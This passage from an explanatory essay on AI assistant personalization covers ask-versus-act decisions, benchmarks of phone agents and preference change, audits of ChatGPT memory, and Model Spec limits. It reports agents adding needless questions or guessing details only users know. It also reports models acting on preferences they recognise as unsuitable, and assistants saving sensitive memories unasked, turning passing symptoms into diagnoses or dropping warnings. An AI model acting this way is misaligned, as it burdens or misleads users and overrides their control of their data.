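Five examples may therefore be enough to choose a tone, because a user who finds an answer too formal can say so with about as much effort as answering a question. A wrong guess about a medicine or an investment can be thousands of times worse than having to answer a question, and five choices that may all share one cause can't justify the confidence needed to guess. Moral choices are also hard to predict because people don't always answer the same way. In the larger kidney study, people gave their usual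 answer to hard comparisons only 86–88% of the time, so even a perfect model of their values could not predict their next answer to one with 0.90 confidence.

Asking can also lead to mistakes. If users misstate what they want in 5% of replies, and the loss is 100 for a mistake and 1 for asking the question, then asking has an expected loss of 1 + 5 = 6. For decisions like that, the assistant may do better to explain the options and let the user choose, which takes longer but gives the user a chance to notice a misunderstanding. The user's choice is also a decision rather than a prediction, a distinction Funer and Hempeler made about advance directives.

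### What the history can't answer

The calculation assumes that the assistant knows which choices are still open. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate a phone could identify those choices. The agents used 26 simulated iPhone apps on behalf of one fictional user, Jordan Avery, and could read a log of 3,051 things Jordan had done. Many of the 130 requests left out details that the log could not supply. For example, past reservations show Jordan's usual restaurant, but not how many people are coming tomorrow or when. The agent had to ask for those details, and a language model playing Jordan answered.

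The table shows results for four of the seven agents.

| Agent | Right on details in the log | Right on details only Jordan knew | Share of those details it asked for | Share of its requests that were necessary | Tasks completely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 51% | 44% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 42% | 26% | 60% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 40% | 24% | 77% | 36% |
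| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 21% | 11% | 71% | 30% |

The agents could operate the apps well enough, and Claude Opus 5 completed 92% of the required actions. But they asked too few questions, and between 23% and 40% of those they asked were unnecessary, because the answer was in the log, the detail was irrelevant, or they had already asked.

Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway, and sometimes it never noticed. One agent that had to book a round trip left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged, as if there were no choice to make. Better calibration would not fix this, because the agent never formed a guess about the dates.

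More history helped only with details that could be inferred from it. Qwen3.8-27B's score on those details rose from 35% to 63% when it could read the 50 most relevant events instead of none. But as it received more history, its questions covered a smaller share of the details that only Jordan could supply, down from 34% to 21%. A long record may make a model less likely to identify missing details.

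Ning and colleagues also had two agents look for gaps and ask about them before starting a task. This raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 got completely right from 39% to 54%. For every 100 details only Jordan knew, the agent asked for 85 instead of 26, but its needless requests rose from about 17 to about 115. It made roughly four extra requests for each extra detail it got right, so the step is worthwhile if a wrong detail is worse than about four extra questions. That is surely true of a flight on the wrong date, but may not be true of a poorly chosen playlist.

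The benchmark leaves out the hardest cases. Where the log gave weak or mixed evidence, the researchers revised it until it showed a clear preference, so agents rarely had to choose between asking and acting at a confidence around 0.80, where the choice is difficult. The simulated user, Jordan, also never got tired of questions. Where they could, the researchers picked answers that differed from the apps' default settings, which makes accepting the defaults without asking look worse than it would in ordinary use.

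### When a preference may have changed

A preference can become uncertain after the assistant has learned it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that she likes savory food. She later talks about trying local bakeries, and finally says that she now enjoys some sweet things too. Her preference is first established, then uncertain, then revised. Annotators in five languages read 500 dialogues with preferences in these three states and chose the reply they liked best.

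| What the reply mainly does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing to one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjusts to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

The annotators clearly disliked replies that acted on a doubtful preference, but they had no clear favorite among the alternatives and liked offering options about as much as asking. However, they were judging other people's conversations, and the study did not vary how serious a mistake would be.

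Eight models then wrote their own replies. They used an acceptable approach in 83% of replies when the preference was established, 37% when it was uncertain and 48% when it had changed. When they only had to choose among four ready-made replies, two of which were acceptable, these figures were 90%, 82% and 84%. When told the right approach, they carried it out 95% of the time. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that models could recognize unsuitable preferences but used them anyway.

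The scoring may exaggerate the failure because it counted only the main approach in each reply. Many replies that acted on the old preference also asked a question or offered an alternative. A reply that recommends a savory dish and asks whether the user would like something sweet could suit many people.

Prompts did not reliably help. Showing the models examples of good replies raised their scores by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered them by 3.4 points for established ones. The models became more cautious overall, when they needed more caution only about doubtful preferences. Further training worked better. In four small open models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward that pushed each model's internal representation of its approach towards the approaches people preferred raised the share to 65.5%.

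### Defaults, limits and fading evidence

When an assistant can't safely guess what a user wants and a question isn't justified, it can use the same default it would use for anyone else. The user often loses little. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* by Zhang, Liu and August (2026), annotators judged 54.6% of personalized replies to be no better than generic ones, even though the models were given only facts about the user that people considered relevant. The users themselves, who did not do the judging, might have noticed benefits that the annotators missed. Defaults also fail the same people every time. If everyone gets brief answers, the 20% of users who want detail never get it.

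An assistant can also apply a preference only in the setting where the user showed it. Zhang and colleagues looked at 1,225 cases in which annotators doubted a fact that a model had inferred about a user. In 54% of them, the model had generalized too far, for instance by concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Recording only the request would avoid this mistake.

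An assistant learns more slowly if it treats each setting separately. In the earlier formality example, five answers gave an average squared error of 0.44. If the assistant treated those answers as evidence about five separate settings, it would have one answer for each and an error of 0.80, even if the user wanted the same formality everywhere. A hierarchical model can compromise by using evidence from one setting as partial evidence about the others.

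Developers can also check inferred facts before an assistant uses them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the annotators' judgments and had it send doubtful facts back for revision. In a test with 250 facts, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

The assistant can also give old evidence less weight over time. Suppose a user has picked the detailed option three times, and the weight of those picks halves every month. The chance that the user wants detail falls from 0.94 to 0.67 after one month and 0.41 after two, and keeps falling towards the prior of 0.20. If the penalty for a wrong guess is still 10, the assistant would start asking again within a month. This protects users whose tastes change, but large changes were uncommon among the real people Li and colleagues followed, even after a life event. The repeated questions would mostly bother people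 who still want the same thing. Some facts, such as a nut allergy, should not lose weight at all.

### Who controls the profile?

Users who can read and edit their profile can correct a wrong inference directly. The value profiles described earlier are short enough for this, but users have to find time to read them and notice the errors.

ChatGPT's memory shows how little users have contributed to such profiles so far. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the donated chat histories of 80 people, which contained 2,050 memories. They searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Only 4% of the memories followed a request, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. Only 25 of the 80 people had requested any memories.

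A keyword search can miss requests that are worded differently, but a larger audit had almost the same result. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched in several languages and allowed for typing errors. In data from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, they found that the system had created over 95% of memories without being asked.

Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of these memories came directly from what the user had said. But 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and 7% contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health. Zaman and Hoque found that the system tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses, which is the same overgeneralization as in the French example, but with higher stakes.

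Users could view and delete these memories, so the 96% measures only who created them. The data in both studies also predate the system OpenAI announced in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process now builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations and updates it as time passes. Users can read a summary, correct or dismiss details, and specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* adds that users can see, edit or delete the information ChatGPT used to personalize a particular answer.

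These tools make mistakes easier to correct, but the system still decides what to save. They also work best for mistakes that users can see. Someone who lives in Boston will notice a recommendation for a restaurant in Singapore, but someone whose profile lists a taste for short answers may never learn that an answer left out a warning. Showing users the evidence behind each entry would help, and a memory like HabitusMem already stores that evidence.

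### Should some behavior be off limits?

Developers can also keep some of an assistant's behavior the same for every user. Two earlier results support this. Training on one user's comparisons can weaken a reward model's safety, and an assistant that remembers a user's preference for short answers can leave out critical warnings. If everyone gets the same warning, a mistaken inference about a user can't remove it, though people who already know the danger have to read it again.

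Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for limits in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models*. They argue that a few developers usually decide how a model should behave for hundreds of millions of people, and that personalization could give more weight to users whose values differ from the developers'. But without limits, it could also invade people's privacy, reinforce their biases and exploit vulnerable people. Some of these harms affect people other than the user, so the user's consent is not enough to justify them.

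An earlier, 2023 version of Kirk and colleagues' paper proposed three levels of control. Governments would set restrictions that nobody could change, companies would add their own, and users would adjust whatever remained. They leave open exactly where the limits should be and who should decide.

#### What users can change now

In practice, developers draw most of these lines themselves. OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) combined what OpenAI described as a relatively small set of fixed rules with a larger set of defaults, and gave each instruction a level of authority. Users could not change the rules at the highest levels, which mostly guarded against serious harm, or override the instructions of a developer who had built a product on the model. They could change some defaults by asking. They could change others, called guidelines, without asking directly, because the model could infer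 what they wanted from context or past conversations. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrode the guideline against swearing.

That version also barred personalization from overriding anything with more authority than a guideline. The assistant could therefore change minor defaults based on an inferred preference, but it needed an explicit request to change more important ones. This roughly matches the ask-or-act calculation, with the level of authority used as a proxy for how harmful a mistake would be.

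OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users still direct the model within boundaries that OpenAI and developers set. The new version explains how memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, and it drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges it "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. With fewer rules about style, though, more will depend on how well the model judges what each user wants.

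*Claude's Constitution*, a comparable document from Claude's maker, Anthropic, is the final authority on how the company wants its general-access models to behave.

#### Do limits impose the developer's values?

Critics can object that limits like these replace the user's values with the company's. A rule against helping to build a bomb has wide support, but rules about swearing, political neutrality or how often to mention risks reflect the taste of whoever wrote them. If personalization is meant to take some of the power to make these choices away from developers, letting them set its limits partly defeats the purpose.

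Even without the limits, the developer would influence what the assistant does by choosing the prior, the features the system can learn and the default for new users. These choices still have a large effect after five examples. Fixed rules at least have the advantage that anyone can read and criticize them.

The objection is stronger against limits on what a user can request than against limits on what an assistant can infer. A user who wants no risk warnings can still ask for that if a rule only stops the assistant from inferring it, but can't have it at all if the rule also forbids the request. Limits on inference are therefore much easier to justify, especially when the inference depends on five examples. Limits on requests need a separate justification, such as preventing harm to other people.

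### Following a role instead of a preference

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are a poor guide to what people value, partly because people construct many of their preferences on the spot and can't always rank their values on a single scale. They think an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone the system affects should have a part in agreeing on those norms.

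A pharmacist will tell a customer that a new medicine is dangerous with alcohol, even if the customer has ignored the last five leaflets, because warning people is part of the job. The pharmacist doesn't need examples of the customer's choices to know this. Role norms are therefore most useful at the start of a relationship and when the stakes are high, which is when a handful of examples helps least.

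Norms are less useful for everyday matters. No norm determines whether a user wants a window seat, or whether an email to a friend should include a joke. The role of a general-purpose assistant is also much vaguer than a pharmacist's, because the same system may act as a tutor, a secretary and a companion on the same day. And people would have to agree on the norms, which would probably suit the majority best, as pooled training does.

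The two approaches can be combined. Good professionals pay attention to what their clients want, and their role includes knowing when to ask. A travel agent can book a regular client's usual seat without checking, but should confirm the dates. The agent should also tell any client whose passport is about to expire, even one who dislikes long emails. On this view, the norms of the role determine which choices an assistant may infer from a few examples, which it has to ask about, and which it should handle the same way for everyone.
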